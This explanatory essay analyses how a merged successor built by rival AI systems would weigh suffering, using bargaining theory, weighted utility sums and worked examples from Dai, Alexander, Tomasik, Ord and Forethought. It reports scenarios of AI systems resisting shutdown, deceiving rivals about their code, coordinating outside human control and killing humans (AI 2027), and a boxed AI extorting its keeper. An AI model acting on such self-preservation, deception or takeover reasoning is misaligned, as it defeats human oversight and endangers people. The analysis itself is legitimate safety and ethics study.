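# How a compromise utility function among rival AI systems would treat suffering

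## What it means for rival AI systems to merge their goals

A compromise utility function is a single goal that rival AI systems agree on and that one shared successor pursues for all of them. It is usually a weighted sum of their original goals. The parties build the successor together, check that it will pursue the agreed goal, and hand over their resources to it. Writers on AI have discussed such a successor since at least 2008, as something very capable machines with different aims might prefer to fighting or endless bargaining.

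A merged successor would control whatever the original systems had controlled. If their combined reach were large, the amount of suffering in the world could depend heavily on which goals the compromise included and how much weight each received.

No AI systems have merged in this way. Work on the idea consists of arguments, bargaining theory, some fiction and small worked examples. The figures in these examples are there to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

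### Utility, expected utility and the weighted sum

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a paper about machines that act for more than one owner, uses a cake as an example. Alice's utility is 0 if she gets no cake, 20 if she gets half and 30 if she gets all of it. The second half adds less utility than the first, as more of the same thing usually does.

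Most choices have uncertain results, so decision theory uses expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If Alice tosses a fair coin for the whole cake, her expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. She does better with half a cake for certain, which is worth 20 to her.

Suppose a robot has to divide the cake between Alice and Bob, who values cake exactly as she does. The robot needs one goal, and the usual candidate is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are Alice's and Bob's utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that multiply them. With weights of 0.5 each, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving all of it to one person scores 15, so the robot splits it. With weights of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, splitting still scores 20, but giving Alice everything scores 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

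Bob gained nothing from his weight of 0.3. The same could happen to a party that cares about suffering. Even if the compromise included a term for suffering with a sizable weight, the successor might act as if the term were absent. How parties would choose the weights is therefore a large, separate question.

The case for using a weighted sum rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. Sensible parties would not knowingly choose a policy that falls short of this. Harsanyi showed that when the parties agree about the likely results of every policy, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

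Critch and Russell prove that this fails when the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from a plain split. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan, because the colour makes no difference to how much anyone enjoys the cake. In the corrected version, a party's weight rises or falls over time according to how well its predictions match what the machine observes. If a party brought a concern for suffering into the bargain, that concern could therefore lose weight after a run of bad predictions about something unrelated. The party would have accepted this risk because it expected its own predictions to come true.

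### Where the merger idea comes from

In *trade or merge?*, a short message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) started with two corporations that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging removes some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses an organisation suffers because the people who work for it have interests of their own.

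AIs might avoid the cost of supervision. In Dai's proposal, two AIs build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and they transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They have to verify its goal only once, during construction. Nobody needs to supervise it afterwards, because the agreed goal is the only goal it has. If the two original AIs traded instead of merging, they would keep incurring the usual costs of trade for as long as they both existed.

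Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remained. AIs that could not merge but could modify themselves might get much the same result by all adopting one combined utility function. They would need a way to enforce the switch, such as a trusted third party, and Dai noted that the process might stall when only two blocs were left and no third party existed.

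In a closing aside, Dai has the new AI average the original AIs' beliefs as well as their utilities, which now looks like a mistake. In the cake example, a robot with averaged beliefs would still ignore the colour once it saw the cake, and at least one of the two owners would expect less than the 27 available to both.

Ten years later, Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) gave the best-known illustration and called the deal a "values handshake". Alexander published the essay on April Fools' Day and offered it as speculation. In it, humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, war is a poor option for both. Either might lose everything, both would have to divert resources from their goals to weapons, and even the winner might end up too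 weak to resist a third power. A losing superintelligence might also have a scorched-earth option, such as setting off a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. And if both machines can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

So if both AIs agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a fight, they merge by rewriting themselves as a jointly designed successor that aims for a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander thinks this would also be better than a treaty that gave each side half the universe, because the successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited best and would face outsiders as one power.

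A 60-40 weighting of the two goals can still produce only paperclips, though. Suppose every lump of matter can become either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and each AI's utility is simply the number of its favourite items. A successor that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks will then make everything into paperclips, for the same reason that Bob got no cake. To get an actual mixture, the parent AIs would have to write the proportions into the goal, or their utilities would have to level off as the items accumulated. Alexander does not go into this, and did not need to for his purpose, but a thumbtack AI would need to consider it before agreeing to merge.

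### Three attitudes to suffering

Neither of Alexander's machines gives any weight to suffering. Other merging systems might differ much more widely than these two, but three broad attitudes toward suffering cover most of the relevant cases.

Suffering-averse values count suffering anywhere as bad in itself. A second example in *The Hour I First Believed* comes close to including such values. One superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings, while another, in a different universe, wants paperclips. The paperclip maximiser spares a small civilisation in its universe, and in return the protector turns an uninhabited star in its own universe into paperclips. This is roughly a moral trade, an exchange that each party judges an improvement by its own moral values, although wanting paperclips may not count as a moral value.

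Suffering-indifferent values give suffering no weight in either direction. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, gives a more detailed one. Its AI researcher, Agent-4, wants to keep doing research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It cares almost nothing for human preferences, which the scenario compares with how little most humans care about the preferences of insects.

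Indifference can still do enormous harm. Later in *AI 2027*, the leading American system and its Chinese rival agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both. By 2030 its factories and solar panels have filled most of the available space, the remaining humans are in the way, and it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Consensus-1 does not aim to make anyone suffer; the suffering is a by-product of some other goal. The story is fictional and is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows a compromise between two indifferent parties that leaves out everyone else.

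Sadistic values count some or all suffering as good in itself. For example, a system's makers might train it to want the members of an enemy group punished forever, with no further purpose. A painless substitute would not satisfy this system, because it values the suffering itself. A system indifferent to suffering would use a painless method whenever it worked equally well, and might accept a slightly worse one if it got something small in return.

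Cruel behaviour alone does not show which attitude a system has. Alexander retells a thought experiment by the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which an AI locked in a box threatens to torture a million conscious simulations of its keeper unless he lets it out. That AI may be wholly indifferent to pain. It sees torture as a means of getting out, so a better offer could persuade it to stop.

### When a party would agree to join

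In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the payoff each party expects if they reach no bargain. A party joins only if the bargain gives it at least that much, a condition called the participation constraint.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 is the leading American AI and DeepCent's system is its weaker Chinese rival. Gatlen supposes in *AI 2027 Response* that open conflict would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent's system in control. If each system values control at 1 and anything else at 0, the disagreement point is 0.4 for Agent-5 and 0.1 for its rival. Gatlen considers a contract that deletes one of the two at random, giving Agent-5 an 80% chance of control and DeepCent's system a 20% chance, which doubles both scores. Any lottery that gave Agent-5 between a 40% and a 90% chance would satisfy both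 participation constraints. This range exists because the lottery avoids the risk of mutual destruction.

This is a lottery rather than a merger, but the parties would judge a merger the same way. Each party uses its own scale to score the world that the successor would make, then compares that score with its disagreement payoff.

A party that hates suffering may value conflict and compromise quite differently. A weaker system that hates suffering and expects the stronger one to fill the universe with it might score its own control as 1, mutual destruction as 0 and its rival's control as −1. Conflict is then worth 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 to the weaker system, and Gatlen's contract is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. It would reject the contract even though its own chance of control would double, because the chance of its rival's control, which it fears most, would double too. It would accept a lottery only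 with at least a 35% chance of winning control, compared with 10% when it cared only about its own control.

A merger might be easier to accept than a lottery, since one successor can serve several goals at once. But the suffering-averse party would have no reason to welcome a term for suffering if the term never changed what the successor did.

### Would such mergers happen?

Dai's proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function to contribute, but large neural networks do not come with one written down. Gatlen argues that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, and gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with better than 99% accuracy. Gatlen labels these figures as intuition, but the worry behind them is reasonable. If rivals needed years to work out their own values, newer systems might overtake them first,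 or they might decide to fight.

Two AIs may not need the formula, since they could negotiate terms in some other form and train a successor to carry them out. *AI 2027* takes this route, reasoning that whoever can align a superintelligence to a written specification can also align it to a treaty. The scenario concedes that this is impossible today and would require solving technical alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its builders intend. A goal of reducing suffering is also probably harder to state, copy and check than a goal of making paperclips, because it needs an account of which beings suffer and how much.

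Fraud is also a problem, because an AI can send its rival source code that it doesn't run, and the rival has no easy way to check. Dai anticipated part of this problem, since checking a new machine during its construction seems much easier than proving what an existing one is running. This helps the rivals verify the successor's goal, but it doesn't ensure that both of the original AIs hand over everything they own.

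*AI 2027* suggests gradually replacing both systems with the new AI while each side monitors the other. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's. Hidden data centres become riskier to keep as that share grows, because the new AI running on their owner's infrastructure will search for them. The arrangement offers the least protection at the start, when little of the infrastructure has been replaced.

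Gatlen raises a harder version of the verification problem, in which the weaker AI may be unable to tell whether the stronger one is deceiving it while they design the successor. Like a used-car buyer who cannot inspect the engine, the weaker AI would demand better terms to cover the risk, possibly better than the stronger one would grant. Some doubt remains even in a fictional scenario that favours a deal, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Three AIs design a new system to enforce their division of outer space, and afterwards they are fairly certain, but not entirely confident, that the division is among its goals.

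Human control could keep some systems out of a merger. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works seemingly could not merge with one that does not. If the systems that best reflect human compassion are also the ones people keep under such control, the others would settle how the merged system treats suffering without them.

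Finally, there may be no rival to merge with. *The Polarity Problem* describes the natural first expectation that a single system will end up in charge if the first power-seeking general AI gains power quickly compared with the delay before the second appears. It warns that this is too vague, because it does not specify which factors matter or how they combine. A system with an overwhelming lead would have little reason to share control, and its own attitude to suffering would determine how suffering was treated. It is unclear whether a lead of a few months would be enough. Gatlen expects such a lead to open a wide gap in ability, but still gives the weaker system a roughly 70% chance of having enough leverage to make a deal worthwhile, provided that negotiating costs nothing. For instance, the weaker system could persuade its government to bomb the leader's data centres.

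## Why indifferent systems might give up causing suffering at a low price

If a weaker system hates suffering and its stronger rival is indifferent to it, the weaker system can use what leverage it has to ask the rival to switch to painless methods. The rival would hardly mind switching, so even a weak party might prevent a great deal of suffering.

For such a compromise to work, most future suffering would have to be a by-product of pursuing other goals, and painless ways of reaching those goals would have to take few extra resources. The suffering-averse party would need bargaining power, such as resources or a real chance of winning a fight, and the parties would need a way to ensure the deal was kept.

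### Trade between people who disagree about morality

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to help people in poor countries. He thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the cause he cares about.

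Paul never comes to care about animals. Victoria doesn't have to offer him much in the deal, because he was eating meat only for convenience and gives up very little by stopping.

Ord counts a trade as moral trade if differences in moral views make it possible, even if only one side sees a moral gain. For example, Victoria might pay a stranger to stop eating meat. A bargain with a paperclip maximiser would therefore qualify.

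Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies similar reasoning to a race for the first artificial general intelligence between deep ecologists, who want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce wild-animal suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the expected value of racing is 50 for each.

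The welfarists propose to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals that don't suffer at the worst moments. If the ecologists consider this about 60% as good as total victory, each side is certain to get about 60% of what it would get by winning outright.

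The welfarists and the ecologists can both gain from a deal because the ecologists value some animals much more than others. Tomasik illustrates the trade-off with a formula that gives the ecologists a score of 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' score. Raising W from 0 to 20 lowers the ecologists' score by 4 points, while raising it from 80 to 100 lowers it by 36. Under this formula the ecologists lose more with each further reduction in suffering, so a bargain would probably reduce suffering without eliminating it. In the deal Tomasik imagines, 40% of the suffering animals remain.

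Tomasik also compares suffering to pollution. Many groups might want to run learning programs that contain "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger computation that suffer as they run. Groups that object could bargain for programs that don't suffer, even if these need slightly more resources. The economist Ronald Coase made the same point about factories and their neighbours, who can settle a dispute over smoke themselves if bargaining is cheap enough. In Tomasik's version, the objectors give up their chance of controlling some stars and planets in exchange.

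A group whose only aim is to reduce suffering may be unusually willing to give up resources. It needs some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but it isn't trying to fill the universe with anything, unlike a paperclip maximiser, which would want every planet it could get.

### Paperclips with and without pain

Suppose party A wants only to minimise suffering, S, so its utility is −S. Party B's utility is its paperclip output, scaled so that full production is 1. B can use a painful process, with output 1 and S = 1, or a painless one, with output 0.98 and S = 0. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

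A merged successor maximises w_A × (−S) + w_B × output, where w_A and w_B are the two parties' weights. The painful process scores w_B − w_A and the painless one scores 0.98 × w_B. The successor therefore picks the painless process whenever w_A is more than 2% of w_B. With weights of 3 for A and 100 for B, A gets everything it wants. (The 2% threshold holds only for these units of suffering and output, and choosing a common scale is a problem in itself.)

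When Alice and Bob divided a cake, Bob had a weight of 0.3 and got nothing. Any slice he received would have been taken from Alice, whereas B gave up only a fiftieth of its output to meet A's wishes.

Both parties also have to prefer the merger to their disagreement points. Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.1 and the fight would destroy nothing. If A wins, there are no paperclips and no suffering. If B wins, it runs the painful process at full output. Fighting is then worth −0.9 to A and 0.9 to B, while a painless merger is worth 0 to A and 0.98 to B. Both therefore prefer the merger, in which B gives up 2% of its output to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything.

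More generally, B will accept entirely painless production as long as the share of output it loses is no greater than A's chance of winning. If A's chance were only 1%, B would expect 0.99 from fighting and would turn down the 0.98 it would get from entirely painless production. A could still ask for half of production to become painless, and B would lose only 1% of its output. Suffering would fall by 50%, whereas fighting would lower expected suffering by only 1%. This is why the argument appeals to people who expect suffering-averse values to be weak.

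As with paperclips and thumbtacks, fixed weights alone would not produce this half-and-half split. The parties would have to write the split into the goal or choose by lottery which process the successor uses.

### How much suffering would be a by-product?

Factory farming is the clearest present-day example. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms at over 70 billion by 2025. Buyers want cheap meat and farmers want to sell it. Hardly any of them want the animals to suffer, and most would presumably accept a painless method at the same price.

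Future suffering might have similar causes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) lists simulations of artificial life and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, among the most significant potential sources. Even if such programs can suffer, their operators would be running them for the results, not to make them suffer.

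These examples make the premise plausible, but they don't show what share of future suffering would be incidental. They also leave out people who want something that contains suffering without wanting the suffering itself, such as the deep ecologists. Some of them might be happy with robot predators, but Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad that real predators live in his woods even though he never sees them, and who would find robot beasts less satisfying. For someone with this attitude, removing the pain removes part of what they value, so they could lose a lot from a substitute that an engineer would see as a small concession.

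Some people want suffering more directly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) mentions a future coalition that agrees to punish wrongdoers excessively. The paper suggests that such cases are unlikely to dominate, since most people's values are not directly opposed. This may not hold for AI systems, which could end up with goals that few people share.

It may also be hard to tell whether a substitute is painless. Tomasik concedes that robot animals would probably have to suffer to some degree to work properly. If a compromise defined suffering by the behaviour of biological animals, the successor could comply by moving the suffering into machines that showed no sign of it.

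### When painless substitutes cost more

Nobody knows how much efficiency would be lost by replacing painful processes. Tomasik's pollution argument rests on the unmeasured assumption that the alternative programs are only slightly less efficient. The table shows what happens in the paperclip example as this loss grows, with A's chance of winning a fight fixed at 10%. The third column gives the best deal A could get. In that deal, B does no better than it would by fighting, unless all production is already painless.

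| Output lost by going painless | B's payoff if all production is painless | Largest painless share B would accept | Suffering left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 0.9 |

If preventing suffering reduces paperclip production by 10% or less, A can get rid of all the suffering. At 20%, it can get rid of half. In the bottom row there is no painless way to make paperclips, so preventing suffering means stopping production. The best deal then leaves 0.9 units of suffering, the same amount A expects from a fight. Tomasik reaches the same result for a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser. When two goals exclude each other completely and neither party minds risk, neither gains from a compromise.

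War damage would make B willing to concede more. If fighting destroyed a tenth of everything, B's expected payoff from fighting would fall from 0.9 to 0.81, and B would accept fully painless production as long as it reduced output by no more than 19%.

How much B would give up also depends on its attitude to risk. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. For this agent, a 50% chance of using all the matter in the universe is worth twice as much as half the matter for certain, so it would refuse an even split. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. If B valued paperclips in the same way, it would still accept the original deal, because 0.98² is about 0.96 and fighting is worth only 0.9. But it would accept a loss of only about 5%, compared with 10% before. If B instead cared less about each extra paperclip, it would accept a loss of more than 10%.

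So far B has had only one process to replace. A real economy would have many, some much harder to make painless than others. Suppose three processes supply 50%, 30% and 20% of B's paperclips and cause suffering in the same proportions. Going painless would cut their outputs by 2%, 15% and 60% respectively. For each process, the successor compares this loss with the ratio of A's weight to B's:

- With a ratio of 0.1, it replaces only the first process. Half of the suffering remains.
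- With a ratio of 0.2, it replaces the first two. A fifth of the suffering remains, and B gets 0.945.
- With a ratio above 0.6, it replaces all three. No suffering remains, but B gets only 0.825 and would rather fight for 0.9.

Under any fixed weights that B would accept, then, the last fifth of the suffering stays, in the process where pain is most useful. Tomasik gives a similar example of a company that trains robots with a painful but extremely effective learning method. After a long legislative fight, the two sides agree that the company may use the method only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Far fewer robots suffer, and those that still do are the ones the company finds hardest to replace.

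This residual suffering results from giving weight to values that are indifferent to suffering. A successor that does so will accept some suffering in exchange for enough output. If B's weight is ten times A's, the successor accepts one unit of suffering whenever it brings more than a tenth of a unit of output. A successor that A built alone would never make that exchange. In a very large economy, even if only a small fraction of processes produced enough output to justify their suffering under the successor's weights, they could involve more suffering than exists today.

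The gain from compromise also depends on how strongly the more compassionate side objects to suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a deliberately cautious example in which two superpowers are equally likely to build the first powerful AI. One cares slightly more about suffering, so the future contains an amount X if it wins and 1.02X if its rival wins. If they race, expected suffering is 1.01X. A compromise lowers it to 1.009X, a reduction of about one part in a thousand. Even certain victory for the more compassionate power would reduce expected suffering by only about 1%. In the paperclip example, A can remove all the suffering because A cares only about suffering. Most parties with some concern for suffering are likely to be much more like the superpower than like A.

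### A party without power has nothing to offer

If A has no chance of winning a fight and nothing else that B wants, B gets 1 by ignoring A and 0.98 by using the painless process, so it will choose the painful one. Even if the painless process reduced B's output by only a thousandth, B would still reject it because it would gain nothing in return. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power, however unfair that seems. Even if a party weighs every creature's suffering equally in its own values, the bargain will still reflect how much power that party has.

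The beings that suffer usually have no power. Forethought observes that many groups of people ended their mistreatment partly by protesting, striking and organising, which chickens cannot do. Developers could design digital minds that never complain. Such beings would need a powerful party that cared enough about them to use its own leverage to bargain for them.

Some people hope that a very capable AI would treat weaker parties well because of how it makes decisions, even if it is indifferent to them. The hope comes from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Under logical decision theory, a family of theories about how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices, two suitable agents can cooperate in this game. Their cooperation here does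 not show that they would be considerate in general.

Indifferent systems would cooperate only when it got them more of what they wanted. Suppose A controls whether B gets access to the internet, and grants it if B promises to use the painless process. Later, B can keep the promise and get 0.98 or break it and get 1. Keeping it makes sense for B only if A could tell in advance whether B would keep it, and would have refused access to a promise-breaker. If A was only guessing, it would have given a promise-breaker access too, so B loses nothing by breaking the promise.

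To do better than guess, A would have to understand B's mind in detail, including any parts B had arranged to mislead A. People who understood an advanced AI this well could probably build one that avoided causing suffering, and would not need the bargain. But a party depends less on B's decision theory if it already controls something B wants and will hand it over only when it can check B's side of the deal.

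Concentrated power could also leave suffering-averse values out of the bargain. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that AI could give power to a small group, through a coup or extreme concentration of wealth, and that this would probably leave fewer value systems among those who shape the future. If none of the remaining powers cared about suffering, nobody would ask for the painless process, however few resources it took.

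### Trust and enforcement

Paul could eat meat when Victoria isn't looking. Ord calls confidence that the other side is keeping its promise "factual trust", and suggests that friends can build it by asking each other, while strangers can inspect receipts and end the deal if something is wrong, or each put money into escrow and lose it if they cheat. A merger would replace these repeated checks with Dai's single check of the successor's goal. A mistake in that check would be harder to undo, because A could not take its resources back from the successor, whereas Paul and Victoria can each leave their deal at any time.

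Distance makes checking harder. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the far edges of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across, would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and their decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. He therefore suggests that rivals settle their differences before anyone sends out probes, perhaps by agreeing on one compromise goal to spread everywhere. Keeping that goal intact for billions of years in machines that keep learning looks very difficult. If it drifted in a remote galaxy, the suffering-averse party might not find out for millions of years.

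Receipts can't show whether Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, in which case Victoria's money achieves nothing for animals. Ord calls confidence on this point "counterfactual trust", and it is hard to establish because even Paul may not know what he would have done. Similarly, B might have already planned to use the painless process, perhaps because it was easier to maintain. If B hid this, A could give up stars and planets for something that would have happened anyway.

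Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. An AI could build factories that cause suffering for the same reason, which comes close to making a threat. Ord replies that people would stop offering payment if they believed it made things worse overall. This is reassuring for a market in which buyers can learn from experience, but a merger between the last great powers might happen only once, so they might have no chance to learn.

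If deals that reduce suffering and require little sacrifice are possible, we would expect people to be making many of them already. Some people do trade over moral and political differences. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites let voters in different states swap votes so that each vote would do more good where it was cast, and thousands of people posted offers. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to offset donations to the Republicans and the Democrats against each other and send the money to charities instead. It closed before any trades were made, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

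But such trades remain rare. Tomasik suggests several reasons, including that each side may overestimate its own strength and that political donors may care more about showing loyalty than about changing policy. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to remove many of the practical obstacles by making contracts unbreakable and constantly searching for deals that suit both sides. Tomasik is more worried about the period before that, when AI developers may be racing each other and one group might win control before any enforcement exists.

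### Parties that always want more

Even perfectly enforceable contracts create few gains if the parties' goals are hard to satisfy together. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could agree to create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. The essay applies this to digital minds. If improving their lives takes few resources and most people care little either way, the minority who do care could bargain for large improvements.

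Forethought is less hopeful about parties whose values are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. Such parties always want more, and each may have a very specific view of how best to use all matter, so Forethought thinks they are unlikely to gain from trade unless some use of resources happens to suit both. Very rich parties may mostly have linear values, because they will already have satisfied their desires that have diminishing returns.

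According to Forethought's 2026 essay, there is a limit to what two such parties can gain. If each owns one galaxy and they find a way to use both that gives each party 99.999% of the most it could want from them, each only about doubles what it had alone. To gain a hundredfold, a party would need something like a hundred partners and a use of resources that was nearly ideal for all of them, and such a use probably doesn't exist in most cases.

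The limit of two applies to partners with equal holdings. In the paperclip example, A's chance of achieving its goal rises tenfold, from 10% to 100%, while B's payoff rises by about 9%. A gains this much even though both parties have linear values, because almost any world without suffering fully satisfies A's goal, including one full of paperclips.

Eliminating suffering would be harder if A also wanted to fill the universe with happy minds, since B couldn't use those planets to make paperclips. If painless production reduced paperclip output by 2%, A could make all production painless and still take about 8% of the resources for its minds before B preferred to fight. If it reduced output by 20%, A would have to choose between making half of production painless and taking 10% of the resources for happy minds, which would leave the remaining factories as painful as before. A party that cares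 about other things besides suffering might well choose the happy minds.

Forethought thinks the gains could be larger when many parties care slightly about the same goal. In its main example, a million people own a galaxy each. Everyone values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everybody cares about, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, each person would use their whole galaxy for self-simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it, which they value a thousand times as much as the self-simulations they gave up. Forethought calls such goods "moral public goods" and lists improvements in animal welfare as a possible example.

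Less suffering could be another. Imagine 100 systems that each make paperclips by the painful process and cause one unit of suffering. Each system's score drops by 0.001 for every unit of suffering anywhere. None of them will switch to the painless process alone, because switching would lower its score by 0.02 and raise it by only 0.001. But each scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if all 100 use the painful process and 0.98 if they all switch. A merged successor that weighted them equally would add up their small dislikes and choose the painless process, even though each of its makers was close to indifferent to suffering.

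Before the merger, each system has a reason to stay out. If the other 99 join and one keeps its painful factory, the holdout scores 0.999. Forethought finds this problem surprisingly difficult to solve with voluntary contracts. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one party refuses, and a contract that needs only 90% of them lets each party hope that enough others will sign without it. Advanced systems might also modify themselves to stop caring about suffering, so that nobody would bother asking them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund shared goods.

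Its argument also depends on parties putting more resources toward a goal when those resources would achieve more. People today often seem to spend a fixed share of their money on good causes, and rarely increase it when they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar. Systems with preferences like that would not prevent more suffering just because preventing it took fewer resources. Closer coordination also poses particular risks for a suffering-averse party, because a group that can pursue a shared goal may be easier to threaten with something all its members hate.

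The 2026 essay ends up more optimistic about evidential cooperation in large worlds, which needs no contract. An agent that cooperates this way treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents in distant parts of the universe will choose. If it switches to the painless process, it expects many of them to do the same, so it cannot count on them to switch while it does not. This reasoning could lead even a single ruler with no rivals on Earth to switch, if the ruler accepted it and cared slightly about suffering elsewhere. It gives a pure paperclip maximiser no reason to switch, because such a system does not care about suffering at all.

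## How weights and scales decide what the suffering term achieves

In the paperclip example, painless production loses 2% of output, and the merged successor chose it whenever the weight of A, the party opposed to suffering, was more than 2% of B's. This threshold depends on the units in which A measures suffering. If those units were a hundred times larger, the painful process would cause 0.01 units of suffering instead of 1, and A would need a weight above 200% of B's to prevent it, even though neither the factory nor A's wishes had changed. Two parties that agree on weights of 3 and 100 therefore haven't settled how much suffering counts until they also agree on how to measure each other's utility.

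### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Stated exactly, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 starts with parties whose preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of consistency conditions. A party that meets these conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem assumes that the compromise meets them too. It also assumes that whenever every party likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, the compromise ranks P at least as high as Q. The compromise utility function u* then has the form

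u* = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the parties' utility functions and no weight has to be negative.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses this theorem to work out how agents in distant parts of the universe, who cannot communicate, should take account of each other's goals. Like the parties to a merger, these agents have to choose weights, and the theorem barely restricts their choice. It permits a weight of 1 for B and 0 for A. A slightly stronger assumption rules this out by requiring the compromise to rank P above Q whenever one party strictly prefers P and nobody prefers Q. Every party then gets a weight above zero, but A's could still be a billionth of B's.

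The theorem does require the weights to be the same in every state of the world and under every policy, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. A could not ask for a weight of 3 in normal times and 50 in an emergency. If A thinks the badness of suffering grows faster than the amount of suffering, it has to build that into its own utility function before the merger.

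The parties can't easily avoid the weighted sum by following Harsanyi's conditions only loosely, either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when a compromise violates the unanimity condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

### Why utilities have no common unit

Many utility functions can represent the same preferences. If u represents B's preferences, so do 100u and 0.01u, because B would make the same choices under all three. None of them is the natural one. But when a successor adds B's utility to A's, using 100u instead of u has the same effect as multiplying B's weight by 100.

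Oesterheld illustrates this with two people dividing cake, one who likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and one who likes the two equally. Writing their utilities as 4s + v and s + v, where s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla each receives, already favours the first person whenever there is strawberry to hand out. Writing the first person's utility as 400s + 100v describes the same tastes but favours that person far more.

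Normalisation means choosing a common scale, which amounts to choosing the weights. A party that cannot win a larger weight might get the same result by arguing for a different unit.

### Equal weights and weights based on power

Harsanyi, writing about social welfare, proposed giving everyone's utility the same weight. One argument for this is that people would choose it if they did not yet know which position in society they would occupy. Equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utility is measured in a common unit. They also give strong parties little reason to join a compromise. In Oesterheld's example, a compromise gives equal weight to the preferences of a millionaire and a beggar. The millionaire spends half of her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little back, so she would do better without the deal.

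Tomasik instead expects weights to follow power, measured roughly by each side's probability of winning if the fight continued. If A has a 10% chance of winning and B has 90%, A's weight is about 11% of B's, well above the 2% that A needs on the original scale.

A party's power includes its potential to grow, so the date of the bargain matters. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could become much larger and should not settle early for too little. He compares the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Waiting can also go wrong, as when Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and had a lower market value than that by 2012.

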